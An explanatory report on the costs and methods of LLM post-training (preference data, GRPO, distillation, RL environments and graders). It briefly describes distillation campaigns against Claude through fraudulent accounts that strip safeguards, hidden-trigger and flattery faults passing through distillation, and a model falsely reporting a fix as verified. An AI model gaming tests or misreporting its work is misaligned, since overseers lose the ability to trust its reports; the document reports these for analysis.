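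For Olmo 3 Think, the institute paired answers from Qwen3 32B with answers from Qwen3 0.6B. It measured the effect on a 7-billion-parameter development model:

| Training | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 79.7 |
| More SFT, on the 32B model's answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 76.0 |
| DPO, preferring the 32B model's answers to the 0.6B model's | 72.9 | 66.3 | 75.2 |

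Training the model to imitate the good answers made it worse, but using the same answers as the preferred half of each pair improved it overall, though it got worse at following precise instructions. The 32B model showed the same pattern. DPO raised its score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, from 75.8 to 81.9, but lowered its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 83.9 to 80.6.

Using better models to write answers can make preference pairs less useful. For the short-answer version of Olmo 3, the institute first tried to improve an older method in which a GPT model chose between several answers. It used a newer judge, and newer models to write the answers, but the average score was 55.4, compared with 55.5 for the old data. Ettinger and colleagues think the answers were all too good for the pairs to contain much contrast. Adding weak models to the pool and always rejecting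 the worst answer raised the average to 57.4. Combining these pairs with delta-learning pairs raised it to 60.4.

Length was one of the accidental differences. Larger models write longer replies, so the model also learned from the pairs to be wordy. To counter this, the institute discarded chat pairs whose answers differed by more than 100 tokens.

The right amount of data was also hard to predict. Scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while a mathematics score was still rising, so the institute had to find a compromise by trial. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) calculate in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that 97.1% of the computing for DPO across the Olmo 3 family went into such trials and other development work rather than the final runs.

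Delta learning removes most of the cost of preference data for an outsider who wants general ability, but it helps much less with restoring a particular assistant. A larger model will probably explain the sum in the savings question more clearly than a smaller one. But comparing their replies won't reveal whether the original assistant would have recommended a financial adviser, or how firmly, because the original developer made those choices and the two Qwen models contain no record of them.

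### What the developer holds, and what it costs to replace

The developer's human comparisons record such choices. Raters followed the company's own guidelines, often comparing answers from earlier versions of the same model. An outsider can pay for new comparisons, but without those guidelines the new raters will settle many borderline cases differently. Developers also have answers written by specialists, such as doctors and programmers, and reward models trained on all of this data. A company with a popular assistant can also see what people ask it and where it fails, as far as its privacy terms allow. WildChat is a public substitute for these requests, but its conversations were with other chatbots.

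In Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025*, Nathan Lambert estimated what this kind of work had cost. He described his figures as guesses and based them mainly on staff numbers and data costs.

| Model | Estimated cost of post-training | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, early 2023 | Well under $1 million | Instruction tuning only |
| Llama 2, mid-2023 | $10–20 million | 1.4 million preference pairs, RL, safety work |
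| Llama 3.1, mid-2024 | Over $50 million | A similar amount of preference data, larger models, a team of about 200 |
| Tülu 3, late 2024 | Over $1 million | No purchased human data |

Lambert put the price of a comparison at $5 to $20 from a person and less than a cent from an AI model. At those prices, Llama 2's 1.4 million human comparisons would have cost $7–28 million, which could account for most of his estimate for that model. The 200,000 pairs in Olmo 3 Think's preference set would cost $1–4 million from people and under $2,000 from a model. Tülu 3 shows that the whole job isn't cheap even without human data, because staff and experiments still cost money.

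These figures are now old, and more recent spending is harder to assign to any one model. Contrary Research, which writes about companies for investors, reports that Mercor had reached $450 million in annualised revenue by October 2025. Mercor supplies AI laboratories with more than 30,000 experts in fields such as medicine, law and banking, who write and rate answers, draw up scoring rubrics, evaluate models and build RL environments. The revenue comes from all of Mercor's customers, so it doesn't show what one developer pays for one model. Still, it indicates that laboratories were buying human judgment on a large scale long after AI feedback had become almost free, presumably because they needed things that models could not yet supply.

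An outsider with a few million dollars could buy a useful amount of the same work. A hundred thousand preference comparisons at $20 each would cost $2 million. Specialists would probably charge more than $20 per item, and someone would first have to write the guidelines.

### Open data, borrowed judges and synthetic answers

The cheapest substitute is to download data that others have made. The institute has released all of Olmo 3's post-training data, including 2.15 million SFT examples for the short-answer version. Amazon also built its eight-stage recipe for GLM-4.5-Air on public SFT data. Either collection would let an outsider train a usable assistant, the first of the four levels of success.

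Public data is less suitable for a stronger base model. When Geng and colleagues ran SFT on answers from Qwen models of different sizes, their 8B model improved only when the teacher was stronger than it was. In the Olmo 3 experiment, even Qwen3 32B's answers lowered the scores of a smaller model that had already been trained on better answers. Training the base weights of a leading 2026 model on QwQ-32B's answers would probably teach the model the format of an assistant but hold back its reasoning. A custodian of such weights could use a small part of the public data for format and rely on reinforcement learning for the rest, or find a stronger teacher.

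An outsider can download a reward model that somebody else has trained, or ask a general model to choose between answers, but either judge will bring in its own preferences, including a known bias toward long answers. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human raters only about 65% of the time. People disagree with each other as well, so this doesn't make the judge useless. A high score on a reward model benchmark shows only agreement with the benchmark's own labels, which may differ from those of the developer whose assistant the outsider wants to restore.

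Making new synthetic data takes a lot of computing. Morrison and colleagues report that the Allen Institute used about 4.87 million GPU-hours on MI250X chips to generate data for Olmo 3 and filter prompts for the RL stage. They count each chip as two processors, each much weaker than an H100, so the $2 price doesn't apply. Carbon emissions, which reflect energy use, give a fairer comparison. Generating the data caused an estimated 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, compared with 647 tonnes for all of Olmo 3's final training runs, including pretraining.

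An outsider can avoid that cost by reusing the published answers. Generating new ones with a newer teacher would cost money again, but possibly less, since the institute's total covers two model sizes and data for several stages.

Some kinds of synthetic data are also hard to make realistic. For tool use, the institute recorded about 29,000 examples in which GPT models worked with real search tools and scientific databases. It then added 200,000 in which a model made up the whole exchange, including the user's request and the tool's response. The invented examples cover 42,600 functions, compared with 11 for the real ones. But fewer of the invented examples involve several steps in a row, and a model can't learn from them how real software fails.

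### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is already the main shortcut in open post-training. Other models generated almost every answer in Olmo 3's SFT set. Developers also distill their own models, for instance to merge specialist models into one. Distilling a competitor's closed model is the controversial case.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

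| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic used account records, internet addresses and, in some cases, information from other firms to attribute the campaigns to the companies. MiniMax had almost six times as many exchanges with Claude as Olmo 3 Think's SFT set has examples, although an agent can take many exchanges to complete one task. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. DeepSeek's much smaller campaign included asking Claude to grade answers, which Anthropic describes as using Claude as a reward model. Distillation can therefore replace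 a judge as well as a writer of examples.

Copying a model's answers has limits that more exchanges don't remove. A paid interface returns text, usually without the probabilities behind it, and may hide the model's reasoning. According to Anthropic, Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning, and DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers it had already given. An explanation written afterwards may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer. The student model also learns only from the behaviour that the prompts bring out, so thirteen million exchanges about code would contain very little about how Claude responds to someone in distress.

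The same gap affects safety. Anthropic argues that models distilled in this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It has a commercial interest in saying so and gives no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible. If the prompts never ask for anything dangerous, the training set will contain no refusals to copy. An outsider who wanted the refusals would have to include dangerous requests in the prompts.

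Anthropic objects that the three companies broke its terms of service and its ban on commercial access from China. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins, and the answer is unclear. The Allen Institute openly used answers from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in Olmo 3's data. Lambert wrote at the start of 2025 that researchers had largely stopped worrying about whether this kind of work broke OpenAI's terms, which restrict using its outputs to train competing models. A public laboratory might accept that uncertainty, but a regulator or court-appointed custodian could hardly do so and would need written permission.

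A custodian might, however, have lawful access to the assistant it was trying to replace. That assistant would be the best teacher, because it can answer any prompt with the style and judgment the custodian wants to restore, including the borderline cases that public data leaves out. If the custodian also held the finished weights, it could run the original model on its own machines and train the new one to match its full set of probabilities for each token, which carries more information than a single written answer.

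The original would pass on its faults in the same way. The traces that the Allen Institute filtered out of its teachers' answers were easy to spot, but a reader checking a random sample would probably miss a fault found in one answer in 10,000. That fault would leave about 225 bad examples in a set the size of Olmo 3's.

If the custodian knows what the fault is, it can use the faulty answers as the rejected half of preference pairs and corrected versions as the preferred half. If it doesn't, whether the new model learns the fault depends on what kind of fault it is. Behavior triggered by a hidden password would probably not carry over, because ordinary prompts would never trigger it. A tendency to flatter users would show up in thousands of answers, and the new model would learn it.

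## Running the reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its training data during the run, whereas the data for SFT and DPO exists before training starts. An outsider therefore has to run a large text-generation service and a training system at the same time and keep them synchronized. RL took about 84% of the GPU-hours in the final post-training runs for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think.

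### Learning from a group of attempts

Many open recipes build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method used in the random-reward experiments on Qwen. One training step has four parts:

1. The current model attempts each task in a batch several times. The 32B Olmo 3 Think made eight attempts at each of 128 tasks, or 1,024 rollouts per step.
2. A grader scores every rollout, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
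3. The training program compares each score with the average for the same task. The result is the rollout's advantage.
4. The program makes the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage more probable, and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less probable.

In the original version of GRPO, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the rollouts for that task. Suppose the model attempts the savings question eight times. Two attempts reach £16,927 and six forget to compound the interest. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58.

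Ettinger and colleagues left out the division by the standard deviation for Olmo 3, which makes the two advantages 0.75 and −0.25. The division gives extra weight to tasks that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed. With it, a lone success among eight attempts counts 2.65 times as much as a success on a task the model solves half the time, compared with 1.75 times without it.

The training program then adjusts the weights to increase this quantity for each group:

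J = (1 / Σᵢ|yᵢ|) Σᵢ Σₜ wᵢₜ · min( qᵢₜAᵢ , clip(qᵢₜ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) Aᵢ )

- |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in rollout i, so the first factor averages over every token in the group.
- qᵢₜ is the new probability of token t in rollout i divided by its probability before the update.
- clip limits that ratio. Olmo 3 used 0.2 for ε_low and 0.272 for ε_high, so the range runs from 0.8 to 1.272.
- wᵢₜ corrects for differences between the generating and training software, which a later part of this section explains.

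If a token in a correct attempt had a probability of 0.5, the formula stops rewarding an increase once the probability reaches 0.636. If the attempt was wrong, the formula stops rewarding a decrease once the probability falls to 0.4. These limits prevent a few lucky or unlucky attempts from changing the model too much in one step.

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a correct rollout includes a mistake that the model later fixes, training makes the mistake more probable too. It takes many rollouts to separate the steps that usually help from those that don't, which is one reason RL needs so much text.

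### Tasks that teach nothing

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0. The formula then provides no basis for changing the weights, although the attempts cost as much to generate as any others.

When the model solves a task with probability p, the chance that eight independent attempts include both a success and a failure is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

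| Chance of solving the task | Chance that a group of eight teaches anything |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

At a success rate of 1%, the model has to generate about 100 rollouts to get one useful group of eight. The tasks therefore have to match the model's ability, and a set that suited a weak base model may be nearly useless for a strong one.

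To filter tasks for the 7B model, the Allen Institute had the starting checkpoint attempt each one eight times and dropped any it solved more than 62.5% of the time. The institute lacked the time and computing power to repeat this for the 32B model, so it reused the filtered set. During training, the software discarded groups of answers that all received the same score and kept drawing new tasks until the batch was full. An older method generated three times as many groups as it needed, to be fairly sure of having enough.

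The right difficulty also changes during a run. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes GRPO applied directly to the base version of Qwen3-4B on eight GPUs. The model solved 7% of its training problems at the first step, 41% at step 50, and between 50% and 54% from about step 150. Some of the early gain came from learning to give a valid final answer, as the share of rollouts without one fell from 41% to 3%. The median rollout grew from 521 tokens to 3,917, so later steps also needed far more generation.

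### Why generation takes most of the computing

A model generates text one token at a time. For each token, the processor has to read the model's weights from memory and does fairly little arithmetic with them. During training, the whole rollout already exists, so the processor can work on thousands of its tokens at once.

In a typical Olmo 3 run, each step took about 1,000 seconds, and the trainers were busy for only 125 of them. Rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, with a limit of 32,768. Generation would have needed to be over eight times faster before the training software became the bottleneck.

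Morrison and colleagues measured each stage of the 32B models. The costs in the table exclude development work and are based on a price of $2 an hour for an H100, as before.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Energy, MWh | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared by both versions:** SFT on long reasoning, two runs | 18,070 | 24.9 | $36,000 |
| **Think:** DPO | 661 | 0.5 | $1,300 |
| **Think:** RL, generating rollouts | 68,500 | 85.8 | $137,000 |
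| **Think:** RL, updating weights | 27,400 | 12.1 | $55,000 |
| **Instruct:** SFT on short answers | 647 | 0.9 | $1,300 |
| **Instruct:** DPO | 775 | 0.4 | $1,600 |
| **Instruct:** RL, generating rollouts | 2,853 | 3.6 | $5,700 |
| **Instruct:** RL, updating weights | 2,853 | 0.8 | $5,700 |

After the shared stage, Think took 96,561 GPU-hours and Instruct took 7,128. Think used 17 times as much energy, mainly because it wrote much longer answers over more steps. Its trainers processed about 18.7 billion tokens, compared with 564 million for Instruct.

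Generating rollouts used 87% of the energy for Think but only 71% of the GPU-hours. The trainers sat idle about 75% of the time, drawing little power. An outsider renting them would still pay for the idle time, about 20,500 GPU-hours or $41,000. Ettinger and colleagues suspect they split the 32B model inefficiently across its trainers, so some of this waste may be avoidable.

A small RL run on the short-answer version cost about $11,400 and raised the model's score on the 2025 AIME from 23.3 to 57.9. The model's score on AlpacaEval, the test of chat quality, fell from 69.7 to 59.8.

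The cheap preference stage, DPO, is also worth keeping. On a selection of tests, the 7B Think model averaged 70.1 after SFT. RL alone raised this to 71.9, DPO alone to 72.7, and DPO followed by RL to 74.1. Each figure comes from a single evaluation, so the smaller differences may be noise.

### Which version the figures cover

The institute released two versions of the 32B Think model. The RL runs for the first version lasted about five days, including at least a day lost to technical problems. The institute then continued the best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. Morrison and colleagues' table labels the model only as Olmo 3 32B.

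The institute used 160 GPUs to generate rollouts and 64 to update the weights. Dividing the measured GPU-hours by those numbers gives 428 hours in both cases, or nearly 18 days. That matches neither a single five-day run, which would have lasted 120 hours, nor the extension alone, which lasted 504.

The table therefore covers far more than one run of the first version. It may cover most of the training for Olmo 3.1, without the time lost to crashes. It could also add up several runs that the institute made side by side before the first release. The Instruct rows are clearer, because Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct-SFT* lists the 32B Instruct model only as version 3.1. (Ai2 is the Allen Institute.)

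Counting all 26 calendar days on 224 GPUs gives a safer upper figure for budgeting Olmo 3.1 Think, about 140,000 GPU-hours or $280,000. The 21-day extension accounts for $226,000 of that. It raised the IFBench score from 47.6 to 68.1 and the IFEval score from 89.0 to 93.8.

An outsider with the tasks and software can extend a run in the same way. A group using the name AIML-TUDA continued the RL of the institute's 7B Think model for another 1,850 steps without changing the recipe. The resulting model, *Olmo 3.1 7B Think*, improved on instruction following and safety and stayed about the same on reasoning, according to its model page.

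### The software an outsider has to run

The programs that write rollouts (generators) and those that update the weights (trainers) usually run on separate processors. In the simplest arrangement, each generator gets a batch, the trainers update the weights once all the rollouts are finished, and the generators then receive the new weights. A rollout that reaches the token limit delays the whole cycle and leaves the generators that have already finished idle. In one Olmo 3 run, the average rollout was 14,628 tokens and the limit was about 32,000, so waiting for the longest rollouts could have wasted up to 54% of the generating capacity.

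The institute avoided this with continuous batching, which starts a new rollout as soon as another finishes. It also used in-flight updating, which sends new weights to the generators while they are still writing. One rollout can then contain text from several versions of the model, and the generators keep the stored calculations that older weights produced for the earlier text. Ettinger and colleagues found that in-flight updating made generation up to four times faster without reducing accuracy.

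They measured the effect of each change on a small test system with eight A100 processors generating text:

| Software | Tokens per second | Share of memory bandwidth in use |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 system | 881 | 12.9% |
| With continuous batching | 975 | 14.3% |
| With better coordination between processes | 1,358 | 19.9% |
| With in-flight updates | 2,949 | 43.2% |

Even the fastest version used only about 1% of the processors' arithmetic capacity, which shows how strongly memory limits generation. The improved software cut a 7B Think run from about 15 days to six.

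Other developers use similar systems. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a report from the company Prime Intellect, describes a coordinating program that constantly checks for new weights. When new weights are ready, the generators pause briefly, load them and continue the same rollouts.

These methods create a problem because the update formula requires the probability each token had when the model generated it. The weights may have changed since then, and the generating software rounds its calculations differently from the training software, so even unchanged weights can give the same token two different probabilities.

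The factor w in the formula corrects for this. It is the token's probability under the training software divided by its probability under the generating software, and Olmo 3 caps it at 2. If the training software gives a token a probability of 0.30 and the generating software gave it 0.20, the token counts 1.5 times as much. If the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.02, the ratio is 6, but the cap means the token counts only twice as much.

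Another method, called IcePop, ignores tokens for which the two programs disagree too much. *Every Step Evolves* (2025) describes using it to train a trillion-parameter model, with limits of 0.5 and 5 on the ratio. Under those limits, the token with a ratio of 6 would have no effect. NVIDIA uses the same idea for its Nemotron models.

In mixture-of-experts models, the trainer can also send a token to different experts than the generator did. Cursor addresses this by reusing the generator's choices, a method known as routing replay. *Every Step Evolves* also froze part of the router during RL.

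An outsider can build on published RL software. The institute has released its own, and the small Qwen3-4B run used mostly the default settings of verl, another public package. Making the software reliable on a new model is harder. *Every Step Evolves* reports 480 tasks per step, with eight rollouts per task and a limit of 65,536 tokens per rollout. A single step could produce up to about 250 million tokens, and the memory and network problems that arise at that scale may never appear in a small trial.

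### Cheaper ways to start

Low-rank training, often called LoRA, reduces the number of processors an outsider needs. It keeps a large table of weights W fixed and learns a correction BA, the product of two smaller tables, so the model uses W + BA. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it holds 67 million numbers. With a rank of 32, B and A together hold 524,000, less than 1% as many.

Low-rank training mainly saves memory. Ordinary training with a common optimiser needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the program stores gradients and running averages as well as the weights. For a 32-billion-parameter model, that comes to 512 gigabytes, which would fill more than six H100s before any text is loaded. With low-rank training, the fixed weights take 64 gigabytes and the correction adds little.

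A small, low-rank correction to the model's weights may be enough for RL, since a pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information about a whole rollout. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab reported in 2025 that low-rank RL matched full training on mathematics in models of around 8 billion parameters. That result doesn't establish that low-rank RL would match full training in a long run across many domains. Low-rank training also barely changes the cost of generating rollouts, so it lowers the cost of starting more than the cost of a long run.

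The same company offers RL as a paid service called Tinker. The customer supplies the tasks, the graders and the training logic, and the company runs the processors. This would let a small team test graders and settings on an open model without building a cluster. It would be less suitable for a custodian's main run, because such services normally offer only a fixed list of open models. The custodian would also have to upload secret weights to another company.

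### What other developers have spent

Costs for a few larger models are in the same range as Olmo 3.1's, or somewhat higher. The commonly quoted figure for DeepSeek-R1 is about $294,000, for 147,000 H800 GPU-hours at $2 an hour. It covers the RL for R1 and its experimental predecessor R1-Zero, plus some data generation. R1 has far more total parameters than Olmo 3, but it uses about 37 billion for each token, close to Olmo 3's 32 billion. MiniMax put the RL for its M1 model at about $535,000, for three weeks on 512 H800s.

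These totals cover successful runs and leave out most of the experiments before them. They also date from 2025, when the longest runs were already growing. ScaleRL, a study of how RL improves with more compute, took one run to 100,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek said in December 2025 that its post-training budget for V3.2 exceeded 10% of the cost of pretraining. SFT, DPO and RL for Olmo 3 Think together took 11% as many GPU-hours as pretraining the 32B model.

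The 2026 recipes probably cost more, because they involve more models and longer rollouts. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports a batch size of 8,192 and 16 rollouts per task, with the token limit raised from 48,000 to 64,000 during training. These figures cover only the general RL stage, before NVIDIA added the contributions of more than ten specialist models.

### Training specialists and merging them

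The institute trained Olmo 3 Think on mathematics, coding, precise instructions and chat in a single RL run. Training only on precise instructions lowered chat quality, but with the full mix the model got better at following instructions and kept its chat score.

With many more domains, a single run becomes harder to balance. NVIDIA's general RL stage for Nemotron 3 Ultra covered office work, software engineering, search, safety and a dozen other areas. Each area supplied only a small part of any batch, so the model got little feedback on each one per step. NVIDIA's answer was multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which spread among developers in 2026. It works as follows:

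1. The developer trains a separate specialist, or teacher, for each domain, with its own data and RL.
2. A general model, the student, attempts tasks from all the domains.
3. The software sends each attempt to the teacher for that domain, which calculates how probable it would have found each of the student's tokens.
4. Training makes the student's probabilities more like the teacher's.

The student learns by increasing this quantity:

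J = Σᵢ λᵢ E[ Σₜ ( log π_Tᵢ(yₜ | sₜ) − log π(yₜ | sₜ) ) ]

Here π is the student, π_Tᵢ is the teacher for domain i, and λᵢ is the weight of that domain. yₜ is the token the student wrote at position t, and sₜ is the task plus everything the student had written before it. E is the average over the student's own attempts.

Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.5. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the difference in logarithms is +0.47, and training makes the token more probable. If the teacher gives it 0.1, the difference is −1.61, and training makes it less probable. Summing these differences over each rollout, averaging the sums across rollouts and reversing the sign gives an estimate of the reverse KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. A teacher provides a signal for each token, whereas GRPO provides one score for a rollout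 of perhaps 10,000 tokens.

The method is called "on-policy" because the student learns from its own attempts, which the teacher evaluates. In ordinary distillation, the student learns to copy text the teacher wrote, so training doesn't show it how the teacher would continue from the student's mistakes.

Someone who already has an RL system needs little extra software. In the Interconnects discussion, Finbarr Timbers, who worked on Olmo 3's post-training, says it takes only a few changes to the trainer. Holding the teachers in memory can be harder. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve teachers with 250 billion parameters each. At 16 bits per parameter, they would together need about six terabytes, so the team kept copies in ordinary memory and loaded one teacher at a time onto the GPUs.

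#### When teachers and students don't match

NVIDIA's researchers report that they could not simply train the teachers separately and combine them at the end, because teachers from substantially different training pipelines merge badly. Nathan Lambert reads out the passage in the Interconnects discussion. The researchers suspect that models trained on different SFT data reason differently. The student then writes text unlike the text the teacher was trained on, which makes the teacher's probabilities less useful for training the student. NVIDIA had this problem because it developed the teachers and the student in parallel.

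*No Pain, More Gain* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a smaller experiment with five domains, using Qwen3-4B. The student recovered the ability of a finance teacher trained with RL, but struggled to learn from tool-use and medical teachers trained with SFT. Starting from a student made by merging the specialists' weights worked better. The teachers were better at continuing text begun by the merged student than text begun by a student prepared with a short round of SFT, even when the merged student itself scored no higher. Ordinary benchmark scores were therefore unreliable for choosing a starting point.

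Developers have tried several other remedies. NVIDIA repeated the process, starting the second round's teachers from the first round's student. For areas without a specialist, the model from the general RL stage served as its own teacher. Timbers recalls a paper that recommended learning from a teacher's earlier checkpoints first, so that the gap between student and teacher never becomes too wide. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites work in which the student gets a little SFT before distillation when the teachers come from separate pipelines.

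NVIDIA ran distillation in two stages on 128 server nodes. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps and then fell while others were still rising. An outsider would need to test the student model often and save its checkpoints, because the last one might not be the best.

#### How much of the teachers' ability survives

NVIDIA measures recovery for each benchmark by comparing the student's gain with the gain that was available:

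recovery = (final student − starting student) / (teacher − starting student)

If the starting student scores 60, the teacher 70 and the final student 68, the recovery is 80% of the original gap. Timbers went through NVIDIA's results with Lambert and concluded that the final student usually remained noticeably weaker than its teachers, though the remaining gap was not always large. A merged model can therefore be good in every domain and still be weaker in each than the best specialist its developer trained.

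Simpler methods may recover much of the gain. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* cites a study in which carefully tuned distillation on fixed text matched the on-policy method, and merging weights recovered most of the gains. Lambert and Timbers say they don't know how much better the on-policy method is than SFT on the specialists' answers. An outsider would do well to try the cheap methods first.

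The final stage needs tasks and teachers but no graders or reward models, because the teachers' probabilities replace them. So a custodian that received the specialist checkpoints along with the base weights could repeat the merge without rebuilding most of the RL behind it. If the fault came from one specialist, the custodian could retrain or leave out that teacher and keep the others. As with reward models, a handover order would have to list these checkpoints by name.

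If the finished model is the only teacher left, the custodian would probably need to start with SFT on that model's own answers. NVIDIA's experience suggests that a student trained on unrelated SFT data might write in ways the finished model judges badly. If the custodian had neither the specialists nor the finished model, it would have to do the RL itself, which would require tasks and graders.

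## Tasks, environments and graders

A custodian that has to run its own RL needs thousands of tasks for the model to attempt, environments to attempt them in and graders to score the results. Vendors often sell all three together and use the words loosely.

### A repository with a failing test

Most coding tasks start from a change that a programmer once made to real software. As an illustration, suppose a small finance library calculates savings balances but pays interest only on the original deposit. A user reports that £12,000 at 3.5% should grow to £16,927 in ten years, while the library returns £16,200. A programmer corrects the function and adds a test for the new figure. An engineer can turn that episode into RL material as follows:

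1. The environment is a container, a sealed package of files and software that runs the same way on any machine. It holds the library as it stood just before the correction, the right version of Python and a command line.
2. The task is the user's report, with an instruction to fix the problem.
3. The grader runs two groups of tests once the model has finished. The programmer's new test failed on the old code and has to pass now. Older tests, such as one for the balance after zero years, passed before and must still pass.

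The model reads and edits files and runs commands until it ends the attempt. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

The model shouldn't see the tests that decide its score. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026) describes a task in which NVIDIA's model had to make Element Web, a chat application, read some login settings stored under a new name. The model looked them up through a constant that still pointed to the old name. It ran the existing tests, reported the change as verified and failed both hidden tests for the new settings. After RL on other coding tasks, the model made the same mistake, but then wrote a temporary test, saw it fail and corrected the lookup.

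Software can now do most of the engineer's work. In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) processed about 572,000 proposed changes from public Python projects. AI agents wrote the set-up file and scoring script for each container. The system kept a task only if the tests failed on the old code and passed after the real fix. Another agent then looked for scripts that reported success without running the tests. In about two weeks, 64 machines produced 45,320 working tasks for $891,000, or about $20 each.

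### A simulated company

Office work rarely comes with a reusable test, so a vendor has to invent the company as well as the task. Mehta and Chen work for Surge AI, which sells such tasks. In Surge's tool-use set, the model works inside a made-up company with mail, chat, a calendar, tickets and files. An expert writes a request and a rubric listing what has to happen and what must not change. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol then grades the final state of the company's systems and the model's reply.

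The reward is normally c, the share of requirements the model has met. If the model changes something it should have left alone, the reward becomes 0.25c − 0.25. A rollout that meets 80% of the requirements earns 0.8, or −0.05 if it also makes a forbidden change.

A finance task in AutomationBench, a public test of office work, shows why the penalty matters. The task was to send statements to clients with outstanding balances, following company policy. A message in the inbox set a minimum balance, and only one client qualified, but the model never opened the inbox and sent two statements. After training on Surge's simulated companies, it read the message first and sent one. Across the benchmark, the share of attempts that never opened the inbox or chat fell from 74.3% to 41.2%, and the pass rate rose from 14.8% to 27.5%.

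According to Barber and Denain, a coding environment often supports a single task, because setting up a repository is cheap. A copy of a spreadsheet program costs far more to build but may support hundreds of tasks.

In both cases, the model also needs a harness, the program that passes its commands to the tools and returns the results. Gains from training in one harness can shrink in another. Surge's coding training raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, by 6.3 points in a harness used for training, but by only 1.6 points in another, which is within the margin of error. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA trained each type of agent task in at least two harnesses. An outsider restoring an existing assistant would want to include the harness its users already have.

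### What the trade charges

Barber and Denain wrote their account with the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, after gathering answers from 18 people at environment companies and AI laboratories. The prices they collected are rough, but several people gave similar ranges.

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a product like Slack | About $300,000 |
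| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |
| Typical contract | Six to seven figures a quarter |

*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) is the source for the price of a website copy, and it reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. At that price, three hundred copies would cost $6 million. A laboratory buys each copy once and can reuse it for later models.

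Total spending is less certain. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimated that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and projected that laboratories' spending would grow three to five times into 2026. Even a fivefold increase would leave Anthropic's spending well below $1 billion, though the estimate excludes other kinds of environment.

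Later figures show a growing market but not what Anthropic spent. Halluminate, a nine-person company that simulates financial work, had annualised revenue above the middle of the eight-figure range by October 2026, its chief executive told Shao (2026) in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*. Investors valued Fleet, another seller, at $750 million, according to Palazzolo in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*. The training company micro1 plans to spend $1 billion on company data to build similar environments, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*.

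### Computing cost per task

One argument for paying high prices is that a poor task wastes expensive computing. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated how much. They took 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

A laboratory that used the task in five training runs would spend $2,400. They argue that at that level of spending, it makes little sense to save money by buying a $100 task.

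All three work at Mechanize, which sells RL tasks, and their assumptions are on the high side. The $15 was the retail price of xAI's Grok 4, which they treat as the income xAI gives up by using its processors for training. The length was a forecast, based on their estimate that frontier RL tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens in August 2025 and would grow fivefold in a year.

Independent researchers have argued for lower figures. One estimate is $0.10 to $1 for each long rollout and 100 to 1,000 rollouts over a task's life, which gives $10 to $1,000. Retail prices can easily be three times what computing costs the developer, and many useful tasks are short. The result changes enormously with the assumptions:

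| Case | Rollouts × tokens | Price per million tokens | Cost per task per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanize's estimate | 64 × 500,000 | $15 | $480 |
| The same at a third of the retail price | 64 × 500,000 | $5 | $160 |
| NVIDIA's group size, shorter rollouts | 16 × 100,000 | $5 | $8 |
| Roughly Olmo 3 Think | 8 × 15,000 | $10 | $1.20 |

Each row assumes a run uses the task once. The $10 per million tokens in the last row is the cost of RL for Olmo 3 Think, about $192,000, divided by the 18.7 billion tokens its trainers processed. An outsider with a new, inefficient system might therefore pay a price per token closer to Mechanize's than a large laboratory does, even though the outsider's rollouts are much shorter.

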